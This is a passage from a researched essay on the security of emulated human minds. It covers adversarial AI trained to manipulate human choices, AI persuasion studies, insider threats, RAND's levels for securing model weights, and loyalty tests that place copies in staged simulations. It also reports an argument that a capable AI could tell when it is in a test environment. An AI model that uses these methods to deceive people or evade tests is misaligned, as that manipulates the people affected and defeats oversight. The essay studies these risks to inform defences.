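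In a second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about each person's responses. People still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task is closest to fraud. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could entrust some to the adversary. The researchers tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously in the early rounds, which built trust, then cut its repayments sharply and gave back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained to split the money fairly.

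The adversaries had practised on a model of other people, so an attacker does not need an exact copy of the target to get some benefit from rehearsal. The model had no more than ten units, and an emulation would contain far more detail about one person. But the tasks were simple games played for cents, and the participants had no job to lose and no colleague to ask for advice. Rehearsal can therefore carry over to real people, but we can't tell from these games how much it would do so in a case like the accountant's.

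Dezfouli and colleagues also tested adversaries trained on the wrong kind of learner. In simulations of the first task, an adversary trained on human choices steered a simple learning algorithm to the target choice only 55 per cent of the time. An adversary trained on the algorithm managed 58 per cent against the model of people. Each had scored at least 73 per cent against the kind of learner it had trained on, so most of the advantage disappeared. The loss should be smaller for a week-old copy of the accountant, which would resemble the accountant far more closely than that algorithm resembles a human. But an emulation with faulty rules for learning might be a worse guide than its detail suggests, especially for a deception that takes weeks.

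Researchers have also begun using language models to imitate particular people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to AI agents. Their paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), reports that the agents predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Results on newer questions look weaker. In 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies with AI "digital twins" built from people's survey answers and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts. Criminals can already build such imitations, but the imitations are much better at repeating someone's general opinions than at reacting to something new, which a rehearsal requires.

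An emulation might also be open to attacks that no human con artist could devise. Image-recognition programs often make absurd mistakes when someone makes changes to a picture that a person would barely notice, and attackers find these changes by calculating how the program will respond to each one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that some changes designed to fool programs also biased people who had very little time to look. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no true examples of this kind are known for human vision, and that people's mistakes on hard or ambiguous pictures don't count as such. Nobody has been able to calculate a human brain's responses in this way, but an attacker with an emulation's saved state could calculate the emulation's, so neither result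 settles how an emulation would respond.

### Controlling what an emulation experiences

An attacker who controls all of the accountant's surroundings can also remove any evidence that would expose a lie. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones during the conversation, but they could look things up afterwards or ask a friend. A thief could give a stolen copy fake news sites and fake friends that supported the lie. Mistakes in the fake world might make the copy suspicious, but the thief could then correct them and restart the copy.

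Deceiving a stolen copy about where it is may be the easiest way to get secrets out of it. The copy could wake up in a simulation of its usual office, receive what looked like a routine request and type in the password as it normally would, without any threats or argument from the thief. The thief would need to know what the office looked like, but could find out by first asking the copy harmless questions.

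An attacker who controlled an emulation's time could remove several protections that people normally have, including the fact that persuasion wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that only 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An attacker could save an emulation when it was most convinced and restart it years later with the conversation still fresh.

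People are also harder to persuade when the persuader has little time to prepare each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters fell behind the AI mainly because they needed time to think and type. A human attacker who paused the emulation after each message could spend an afternoon researching the next reply, and the emulation would experience it as instant. Running the emulation faster would help an attacker with slower forms of deception. At five times human speed, the emulation would experience a month of apparent friendship in six days. The false friend could be generous until it asked for something, like the adversary in the trust game.

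All of this is untested argument, and it applies mainly to stolen copies and dishonest operators. An outside criminal who faked part of the original accountant's surroundings would also have to avoid suspicion at a real company. Colleagues might notice if the accountant stopped answering calls for an afternoon or mentioned events that had not happened.

### Altering the mind directly

Drugs and brain stimulation already change people's judgement, often without making them seem confused. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate dopamine. In a survey of 3,090 patients published in 2010, Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 per cent of those taking such drugs had problems with compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others. These patients could still hold a conversation and do arithmetic, but certain rewards attracted them more strongly.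 An accountant with the same change might take risks with the company's money that they would never have considered before.

An experiment from 2006 suggests that an interview might not reveal such a change. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex in people playing a game where rejecting an unfair share of some money left both players with nothing. People who received the pulses accepted more of the unfair offers, yet still described them as unfair. An altered accountant might likewise answer every question about suspicious payments correctly but still approve one.

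Claims that a simple chemical change can make someone trusting deserve more doubt. Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people hand over more money in a trust game, but Declerck and colleagues found no overall effect when they repeated the experiment with more people in 2020. Loyalty and suspicion probably depend on many parts of the brain, so an attacker is unlikely to find a single setting that controls either.

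An emulation would be easier to experiment on than a patient. A drug reaches the whole brain and may damage other organs, so doctors limit the dose. Someone with access to an emulation's stored numbers could apply a similar change to any group of simulated cells, at any strength and as briefly as they liked. They could discard the failures and try again, as Hanson described in 1994, and do all of this on a stolen copy before touching the original. This search would be slower than testing lies, because the attacker would have to check each altered copy to make sure that a change that made the accountant more compliant hadn't also made the accountant behave strangely in other ways.

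To use the result, the attacker would have to alter the original while it was running or replace it with an altered version. Anyone with that access could often fake the accountant's approval directly, which would be quicker for a single theft. Alteration makes more sense for an attacker who wants long-term influence. An altered accountant could go on approving payments for years and answer questions about them sincerely, and every new copy the company made of it would have the same change.

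### Rehearsal as a defence

The company could also test lies on copies of the accountant before a criminal does, and correct any weaknesses it finds. It has the accountant's current state, whereas a thief may have an old one, and it does not have to hide 20,000 chips. After a suspected attack, it could also compare the accountant with a saved earlier version, or restore that version.

The attacker still has an advantage, because only one lie has to work. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible lies and 10 of them work. An attacker who tries 300 at random on a stolen copy has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one working lie. If the company tries 300 first and fixes every weakness it finds, it will remove about three of the ten, and the attacker's chance will still be about 92 per cent. The company would have to try about 900 to leave only one, which would reduce the attacker's chance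 to 30 per cent.

Hydari and colleagues offer some hope that fixing one weakness also protects against similar lies. They found that clicking on one fake email made people more likely to click on the next, especially when the two used similar cues, but the effect largely disappeared when the page people saw after clicking appealed to their emotions or urged them to report such emails. Training in San Diego, however, had only a small benefit. A company that discovers a convincing fake finance director might therefore gain more from a rule that no director's call alone can release money than from telling the accountant to be careful.

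Rehearsal also has drawbacks for the defender. Each test deceives a copy that believes it is the accountant at work, and the accountant might reasonably refuse to allow hundreds of these tests. The tests produce a list of lies that work. Until the company has fixed every weakness on the list, a criminal who stole it could deceive the accountant without having to steal a copy to practise on.

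## What human organisations have learned about insiders

A list of lies that work on the accountant would be easiest to steal for people who already work at the company, including the testers who wrote it. Banks, armies and nuclear plants have long experience of trusted people who turn against them or let an attacker in. Their records are evidence about humans, so any lessons for emulations are inferences.

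### Five kinds of insider

A malicious insider acts on a motive of their own, such as revenge or loyalty to another country. A bribed insider might have done no harm if nobody had offered them money. A coerced insider gives in to a threat, a deceived one believes a criminal's request is genuine, and a careless one breaks a security rule because it is inconvenient.

There are only poor figures on how common each kind of insider is, because organisations can count only the cases they discover and often keep those quiet. The best figures are for deceived insiders, since employers can test for them. In the San Diego phishing study, 56 per cent of hospital employees clicked on at least one fake email in eight months. The evidence on careless insiders is mostly expert opinion. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) quotes a security specialist who thinks that careless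 and complacent staff are a bigger threat than malicious ones, partly because they often help outsiders without meaning to. Its examples include John Deutch, who handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA.

Spies are much rarer. The US defence department's personnel security research centre published *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which covers 209 Americans who spied or committed related offences and draws on press reports, books and other public sources. Of these people, 67 began offending after 1989, fewer than three a year. About four million Americans held security clearances in 2015, so the known rate was below one per million cleared people a year.

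The rate can be far higher where someone is offering money. In 2024 criminals began bribing support workers who handled customer accounts for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The workers' employer, TaskUs, accepts that two of them stole data. It had at least 226 people working for Coinbase at the site, so nearly 1 per cent of the staff stole data within months, more than 10,000 times the yearly rate for spies. The comparison is rough because it sets one targeted site against a whole country and leaves out uncaught spies. Still, if an operator's staff have been honest for 20 years, that may only mean that nobody has offered them a serious bribe.

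Coercion seems to be rare but effective. Herbig identifies it as the main motive of five spies who began before 1980 and of none who began later. But Bunn and Sagan cite a review of major crimes that found it often works when criminals try it. In 2004, robbers dressed as police officers went to the homes of two managers of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and took their families hostage. Opening the vault required two managers, so the robbers forced both to help and left with £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) No background check could have prevented this, because the robbery did not depend on the managers being dishonest.

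### How criminals bribed Coinbase's support workers

TaskUs, a Texan outsourcing company, answered Coinbase customers' questions from an office in Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that its workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source familiar with their wages. The people who approached them seem to have belonged to a loose network of young English-speaking hackers. One self-described member said his group bribed the workers and collected the data, then passed it to others who specialised in deceiving customers.

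*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit on behalf of customers that gives a more detailed account. According to the complaint, one worker began stealing records in September 2024 and sometimes photographed as many as 200 customer accounts in a day, at $200 a photograph. The worker would have earned about a third of a month's wages for each photograph, and between five and seven years' wages for a day of 200. The complaint also alleges that the worker and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs denies that the scheme spread so widely and says Coinbase's own employees were also involved.

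The workers could not have emptied customers' accounts themselves. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says the thieves got no passwords, private keys or funds. But they got enough personal information to pose convincingly as Coinbase staff, and customers then sent them money. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase put the cost at between $180 million and $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per customer.

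Coinbase had noticed parts of the campaign months earlier. *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the company had caught and dismissed support agents who were collecting information they did not need for their jobs. It realised that these cases were part of one campaign only after the hacker demanded $20 million on 11 May 2025. Coinbase refused to pay and offered a reward of the same amount for information about the thieves. CyberScoop reports that it also spent more on detecting insiders and planned a new support centre in the United States, where wages are higher and a bribe would presumably have to be larger.

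An emulation's operator could lose a great deal in the same way. A junior support worker with no access to saved states could still sell a thief details of the accountant's office, such as who worked there and how they talked. The thief would need those details to fake the office for a stolen copy of the accountant.

### A spy who could look himself up

Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 until the bureau arrested him in 2001. Bunn and Sagan quote an official report that lists his motives as low self-esteem, a wish to prove his intelligence, a lifelong fascination with spying, money, and confidence that he would get away with it.

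He had good reason to believe this, because he worked in the part of the FBI that looked for spies. He could search the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. When he thought he was in danger, he changed how he communicated with the Russians. He also knew which job moves would require a lie-detector test, and avoided them. For years the FBI's search for the spy focused on an innocent CIA officer.

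Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close supervision. They cite a database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. At an emulation company, these people would be those who read the activity logs and those who test lies on copies. Someone in Hanssen's position could find out which lies still worked on the accountant and whether anyone had noticed the last theft.

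Long spying careers seem to have become less common, according to Herbig's figures. Of those who began spying before 1980, 37 per cent continued for at least five years, compared with 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. Part of this fall may be an illusion, because the data end in 2015. Nobody who started in 2012 could have reached five years by then, and a successful spy from the 1990s might still be undetected and so missing from the list. Surveillance and tips accounted for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection.

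### Vetting, warning signs and grievances

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, drawing partly on a 2011 workshop that compared intelligence agencies, armed forces, bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug manufacturers. They chose cases for what each could teach, so the guide shows how defences fail but not how often. Three failures come up repeatedly.

The first mistake is trusting vetting too much. Organisations that screen their staff carefully often come to believe that only other organisations have traitors. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused for political reasons, and two of them killed her. One was a long-standing guard and her favourite.

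Vetting can also correctly clear someone who becomes a threat later. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Half of the spies in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later were at least 40 when they started. A check on a recruit in their twenties could not have detected a plan they formed 20 years later.

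Organisations also ignore warning signs, even very obvious ones. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. The army kept two sets of records on him. Each base kept its own detailed set and destroyed it when he moved on. The set that followed him contained standard ratings. His superiors made these all positive because removing an officer was slow and unpleasant, and they knew he would soon be someone else's problem. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew he was writing to a known extremist, and each thought the other was watching his messages.

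An operator that used short-lived copies could easily repeat the army's mistake with its records. If a copy made threats or asked odd questions and the operator ended it that evening, the evidence might be lost, and the next morning's copy would start work with the same character and a clean record.

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has studied insider cases more systematically, at first with the US Secret Service. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Carnegie Mellon CyLab, 2006) lists 13 recommended practices based on that research, including secure backups. A 2008 CERT study, which Bunn and Sagan cite, examined insiders who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Before the attack, 97 per cent of the saboteurs had shown worrying behaviour that supervisors or colleagues noticed but their organisations ignored.

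The 97 per cent figure comes from a study of people who had already attacked, so it doesn't measure how likely a worrying employee is to become an attacker. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom will become saboteurs, and 5 per cent of the harmless majority also worry their colleagues at some point. About 510 employees would then cause worry, and only about ten of them, or one in 50, would be saboteurs. Managers who ignore a warning sign are therefore usually right, which helps to explain why they keep ignoring them. At those odds, a mild response, such as a conversation or a temporary limit on access, makes more sense than dismissing the employee.

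The third failure is to let grievances grow. In the same CERT study, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, and well over half of the saboteurs were already seen as disgruntled. Bunn and Sagan recommend fairly cheap remedies, including complaints procedures that lead to action, praise for good work and dealing with bullying bosses. They admit that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to more serious acts such as stealing nuclear material. Resentment is also a less common motive for spying than for sabotage, and accounts for 15 per cent of the motives Herbig records for the most recent group.

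Copying an emulation would make a neglected grievance more dangerous. If a company demoted an emulated accountant on Monday and made 50 copies on Tuesday, it would have 51 resentful accountants. Nobody has tested whether they would act on their resentment, but they would all have the same reason to do so at the same time.

Even good rules fail if staff stop following them. A Russian nuclear institute had an American and a Russian radiation detector outside its vault. Every Thursday a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off for the day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the security contractor told the guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target, and collected $2.2 million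 in bonuses for the guards' performance. An operator that tests its accountant with fake payment requests would also get misleadingly good results if someone warned the accountant first.

### How RAND grades protection against insiders

The closest existing asset to a saved state is a file of model weights, the numbers an AI model acquires in training. Weights, too, are valuable because anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without the owner's permission. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and proposed five levels of protection for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

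| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic limits on access | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specifically, as the level does not cover insiders | Not specified |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, joint approval of sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
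| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A more advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access, a completely isolated network | 8 |

A company could therefore follow industry best practice at level 2 and still have little protection against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. It judged level 5 impossible to reach in 2024. The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has shown that companies at level 3 suffer fewer thefts. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about the remedies. Some thought weights could be safe only if no more than a few dozen people had access to them, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical.

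Another debated safeguard is limiting how fast data can leave, which should work better for an early emulation than for an AI model because the emulation is much larger. At one gigabit a second, copying an emulation's 4-petabyte saved state would take about a year, while copying 4 terabytes of model weights would take nine hours. The limit would lose most of its value if engineers learned to compress emulations, and it would not stop a technician from walking out with the backup drives.

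RAND's levels deal only with theft. An emulation's operator would also have to stop staff from editing the stored mind and from talking secrets out of it. A secret such as a password is tiny compared with a saved state, and is more like an AI company's technical know-how, which an engineer can give away in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the five levels to such know-how. The people consulted for the paper thought even the weakest class of attacker could readily exploit human sources. Insider-threat programmes again begin at level 3, and the main defence at every level above the first is to reduce the number of people who know the whole secret.

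There is little public evidence of what AI developers have done since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of the measures for the two lowest levels, which would leave them largely unprotected against insiders. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though this was becoming less common, and that developers do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights and required a second person's approval for some kinds of access. It did not claim that the security standard it adopted at the time would stop sophisticated insiders.

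### How emulated insiders would differ

Research on human insiders is incomplete. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of studies, reports progress on some types of insider but significant gaps elsewhere. The table compares what is known about people with what seems likely for emulations. The claims in its third column all rest on argument rather than evidence.

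| | Human insiders | Emulated insiders | Does the human lesson transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, loyalty to another country or cause, resentment, a wish to please or be recognised | The same at first, if the copy is faithful | Yes |
| Pay | A bribe can be worth years of wages | A briber could also offer running time | Yes |
| Family ties | Relatives and friends recruit insiders, and criminals take families hostage | Other copies can also be recruiters or hostages | Yes, probably more strongly |
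| Fear of punishment | Prison, usually | A copy that will end tonight has little to lose | Only for copies that expect to go on living |
| Ability to leave | They can resign, and a few spies have fled abroad | They need the operator's permission or a thief's help | Mostly not |
| Change over time | Many turn after years of honest work | A restarted copy has not changed, but one that keeps running will | Only for copies that run for a long time |
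| Being one of many copies | Colleagues have different weaknesses | Copies share most of theirs | No |

Running time could be a very persuasive bribe, because a short-lived copy that did not want to end might betray the company for another year of existence. Almost nobody could pay for that year at early prices, but it would cost only about $350,000 after a thousandfold fall in running costs. The copy could not make the briber keep the promise, but that might not deter it, since spies also accept poor terms. Of the recent spies whose payments Herbig could establish, 68 per cent received nothing, some because investigators caught them first and others because they never asked for money.

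Herbig's study includes 27 recent spies who did not volunteer, and family or friends recruited 11 of them. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, recruited his brother, his son and a friend. Emulations in the same lineage might trust each other more than brothers do, so one compromised copy could be very good at recruiting the others. Criminals could also adapt the method of the Northern Bank robbers, who held employees' families hostage. If they stole a copy of an emulation, they could threaten to torture it unless the original released a payment, without going near anyone's home.

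Punishment is a real threat to human insiders, although 42 per cent of the recent spies received prison sentences of less than five years. The threat would deter a short-lived copy only if it cared what happened to others. An operator could announce that it would stop employing a whole lineage if one member stole, but this might equally make the members watch each other or hide each other's crimes.

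An emulation's inability to leave has advantages for the operator, but it also creates a risk. Eight of the spies who began before 1990 escaped prosecution by defecting, which an emulation could not do without moving an enormous file. It also could not secretly photograph a screen, because everything it said or sent would pass through the operator's machines. It could still give away something small in an ordinary conversation, as some human spies have done from memory. The risk is that an employee who hates their job can usually resign before the resentment turns into sabotage, while an emulation that could not resign would have to keep working for the people it resented.

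Restarting an emulation each morning from a state saved when it was honest would keep it from becoming dishonest over the years, as some human employees do. Each restart would also erase whatever it had learned about fraud since the save. An emulation that ran for 20 years without restarts could change as much as Smirnov or Hanssen did, and errors in its learning rules might cause changes that no human would undergo.

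Copying changes the odds of insider compromise most. Suppose a company employs 100 different people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a particular bribe. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Now suppose the company instead employs 100 copies of one person, that there is a 1 per cent chance this person would accept, and that all the copies would decide alike. The chance that at least one accepts is then only 1 per cent, but if one accepts, all 100 do.

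The copies are much safer than the people against a theft that needs one insider, but less safe against one that needs two particular employees to agree. The chance that both agree is one in 100 for the copies and one in 10,000 for the people. Real copies would fall somewhere between identical copies and independent people, because their experiences would differ after the split. An attacker with a stolen copy could also try different bribes on it until one worked, then offer that bribe to all 100. Even among humans, conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey they describe rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

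## Choosing whom to emulate and testing their loyalty

A company that catches one thief among 100 different accountants can dismiss the thief and keep the other 99. If all 100 are copies of one person, it has reason to suspect every one of them and may have to stop payments until it has trained a replacement. Copies share other weaknesses too, so if the original can't bear to disappoint a superior, every copy will be equally easy to pressure.

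Copying also makes careful selection affordable. Nobody would spend $1 million investigating an ordinary accountant, but if the accountant will be copied 10,000 times, the investigation costs only $100 per copy. However, a foreign intelligence service that got one agent through the selection would gain a whole department of copies, so spies may be more common among the applicants than in an ordinary workforce.

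### Whom to scan first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) base their selection criteria partly on how NASA chose astronauts and how geneticists chose the first DNA donors. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65 (65 is the upper limit for airline pilots). They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, dementia, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and narcissistic personality disorder. They would also exclude the researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Among the remaining candidates, they prefer contented, charitable people who dislike conflict and care more about others' welfare than about power.

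Selection would have three stages. First, the project would advertise as widely as possible and collect basic information, including a short essay. Suitable applicants would then take personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make rather long and tedious to deter the half-hearted. Finally, a small group would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, because people find it harder to make a good impression when living with others than when filling in a form.

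This last stage is sensible, but nobody has shown that the procedure would predict how an emulation behaves. A trained spy might be the applicant most willing to fill in tedious forms and behave well for a year. Some of the criteria may make an emulation less secure. Feygin and colleagues want a gentle personality because they expect the first upload to become superintelligent, but an emulated accountant who dislikes conflict may struggle to refuse an angry finance director.

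They prefer to scan a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one emulation goes wrong. This has a clearer security benefit, because different people have different weaknesses.

Feygin and colleagues also plan lifelong support for the donor, although current methods require a dead brain. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains of people at the peak of their careers. Healthy people who would agree to this are probably unusual in other ways too, and terminally ill volunteers' diseases or treatments might affect their brains.

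Employers might care more about productivity than kindness. Hanson expects competition to favour clever, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable people, and most wages to go to about 1,000 lineages. Caplan, writing at Econlib, predicts that employers will choose "robot-like" people in the first place. Neither selection would favour people who are hard to deceive, and a docile employee may obey an impostor as readily as a real manager.

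Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks the best candidates would combine productivity with suitable values and a willingness to let individual copies end. Such people would be hard to bribe with extra running time, but more vulnerable to someone who convinced them that a crime served their shared cause.

### Testing copies before they start work

Shulman proposes testing the emulation itself with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Copies of a saved state all start with the same motives and loyalties, so an operator could run each test on a new copy and end that copy afterwards. If the results are good, the operator can use the same saved state to start the copies that will do the real work.

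Testers could expose separate copies of an emulation to fake bribes, threats or appeals to friendship. Each test copy would face its test for the first time, and the working copies would remember none of them, whereas a human employee who has turned down one fake bribe may recognise the next. Apart from the ethics of deceiving so many copies, the main obstacle at first would be cost, at about $4 million for 100 one-hour tests.

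An operator could observe an emulation's brain directly, recording every simulated neuron, but might not know which patterns indicate disloyalty. Software might learn to recognise them, but it would need examples from people known to be disloyal. Lie detector research has a similar problem. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a review of the science for the US government, drew its accuracy estimates from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An operator could order copies to commit mock crimes and lie about them, but a copy that steals on instructions isn't disloyal, and its brain activity may differ from a real traitor's.

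The National Research Council also warns that software using dozens or hundreds of measurements will look more accurate than it is unless it was trained on data from hundreds or thousands of people. An emulation would provide billions of measurements, and 1,000 copies of one person would be little better than one example for training.

Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. If this worked, an examiner might learn what the accountant was thinking during a test, but would not learn how the accountant would respond to a threat that nobody had made yet.

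Staged situations have a better record, because police forces already use them to look for corruption. An officer might find valuables at a fake burglary, or an actor might offer a bribe after being stopped for speeding. *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a brief from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that works on police reform, reports that officers failed 37 per cent of 90 tests in New South Wales in 1999 and 11 per cent of 486 tests in New York in 2002. Failure rates depend on whom a force tests and how, so these figures don't show which force was more honest.

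Many tests are also poor. Reviewers of 40 random tests from New York in 1996 found that the officers did not seem to notice the bait in 15 of them. Only 18 per cent of random tests in the first half of that year caught an officer alone, compared with 67 per cent of tests aimed at suspects. Officers can also recognise simple tests more easily and change their behaviour.

An emulation's operator could make sure that the accountant was alone and had noticed the opportunity to steal. But a convincing fake office needs convincing colleagues, and Hanson thinks intelligent characters would usually be too expensive to include in virtual worlds. AI could probably now play many of these parts cheaply, although the accountant might notice something wrong with an AI imitating an old friend.

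Even a well-staged test measures loyalty only to whoever designed it. A dishonest company could use Shulman's method to find an accountant who would help it hide fraud. Shulman recognises the same danger on a larger scale, since a government could fill its army and police with copies of one tested brain state and use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

### When any bribe might be a test

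Tests can change behaviour even when nobody fails them. According to DCAF, New York officers reported many more attempted bribes after testing began, and internal reports of corruption rose by 58 per cent in Moldova. Other changes in those forces may have contributed, but officers who think any bribe could be a test have good reason to report it.

Hanson expects a similar effect among emulations. They would agree to sometimes be put into simulations they could not tell from reality. They would then suspect a simulation in any unusual situation, which Hanson argues would make them especially loyal and reliable.

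Suppose a selfish accountant would gain G from a real bribe and lose L for accepting a fake one. If q is the chance that the offer is a test, the accountant should refuse when

q × L > (1 − q) × G,

which is the same as

q > G ÷ (G + L).

If the bribe is one extra year of running time and the punishment is losing ten, the accountant should refuse whenever the chance that the offer is a test is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An operator that made nine fake offers for every real one would raise that chance to 90 per cent.

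A selfish copy with only one day left to live should accept an offer of an extra year of life unless the chance that the offer is a test is above 99.7 per cent.

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, argues that a very capable AI would know with great confidence when it had left a synthetic environment, because only the real world would explain everything it had ever seen. Such tests might therefore fail to fool it. This is less of a problem with an emulated accountant, who would be no cleverer than the original. The accountant might work in the same virtual office on test days and ordinary days, and the only difference might be who they were communicating with.

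Loyalty tests can do harm by making their subjects suspect that real situations are staged. An accountant who discovered that the company was breaking the law might not dare to tell a lawyer, who could be an actor in a test. Criminals could also exploit the accountant's doubts by presenting a real theft as a drill in which no money would move.

Suspicion also makes the results harder to interpret. An accountant who refuses 100 fake bribes out of caution might accept the first one that seems certain to be real. An operator that wants to deter theft should therefore tell its emulations to expect tests, but one that wants to find out who would steal needs tests that nobody suspects.

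### Looking for ten spies among 10,000

Disloyalty is so rare that even a good test mostly flags innocent people, as do the warning signs that managers ignore. The National Research Council imagined giving a lie-detector test to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee nine times out of ten. Real lie detectors are probably less accurate than this at screening employees.

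If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, it also flags 1,598 innocent people, and only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. If they require stronger signs of deception, they flag only 39 innocent people but catch two spies.

A second test can help if examiners give it only to people who failed the first. When the two tests make independent errors, the proportions multiply. If both catch 80 per cent of spies and flag 16 per cent of innocent people, the numbers who fail both are

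10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 spies

and

9,990 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 256 innocent people.

The table extends this calculation to a third test and compares it with giving everyone the same test again.

| Procedure | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Proportion of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Two independent tests | 6.4 | 256 | 1 in 41 |
| Three independent tests | 5.1 | 41 | 1 in 9 |
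| The same test repeated, with the same result for each person every time | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| One test that requires stronger signs | 2 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

Three independent tests flag about as many innocent people as the single test that requires stronger signs, but they catch five spies instead of two. Such tests may be hard to find. The National Research Council knew of no more accurate test that could follow the lie detector as the second stage.

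A government that applied these tests to its existing staff would have to investigate hundreds of loyal people or risk losing them. But an operator choosing whom to scan needs only a few people, so it could turn away good candidates and reject anyone who failed even one test. After three independent tests of the same quality, about 5,900 of the 9,990 innocent candidates would remain, along with an average of 0.08 spies. The chance that a randomly chosen remaining candidate was a spy would be about 1 in 74,000, down from 1 in 1,000.

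That figure depends heavily on the tests being independent. A foreign agent trained to beat a lie detector would probably also have a false life story ready for the background check. A spy who passes one test may therefore be more likely than other spies to pass the next.

Passing a test once is weak evidence of loyalty, especially if almost everyone passes. After the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen in 2001, it gave lie-detector tests to about 700 staff, and fewer than 1 per cent of them had results that remained unresolved. Even with an optimistic accuracy index of 0.90, a test that flags 1 per cent of people would catch only 30 per cent of spies. The National Research Council thinks Hanssen could have taken such a test three times in 15 years and still done great damage before being caught.

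### Why repeating a test on copies adds little

Giving the same test to 100 copies of the accountant provides no more evidence than giving it to one if the copies start from the same saved state, receive identical inputs and run on software with no random variation. They will all do exactly the same thing, so any error will be repeated in every copy, whether the test passes a spy who knows how to beat it or fails an honest person who looks nervous.

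If the software includes some randomness, testers can repeat an offer to learn how often the accountant gives in to it. But even after 300 refusals of money, they would know little about how the accountant would react to a threat against a relative.

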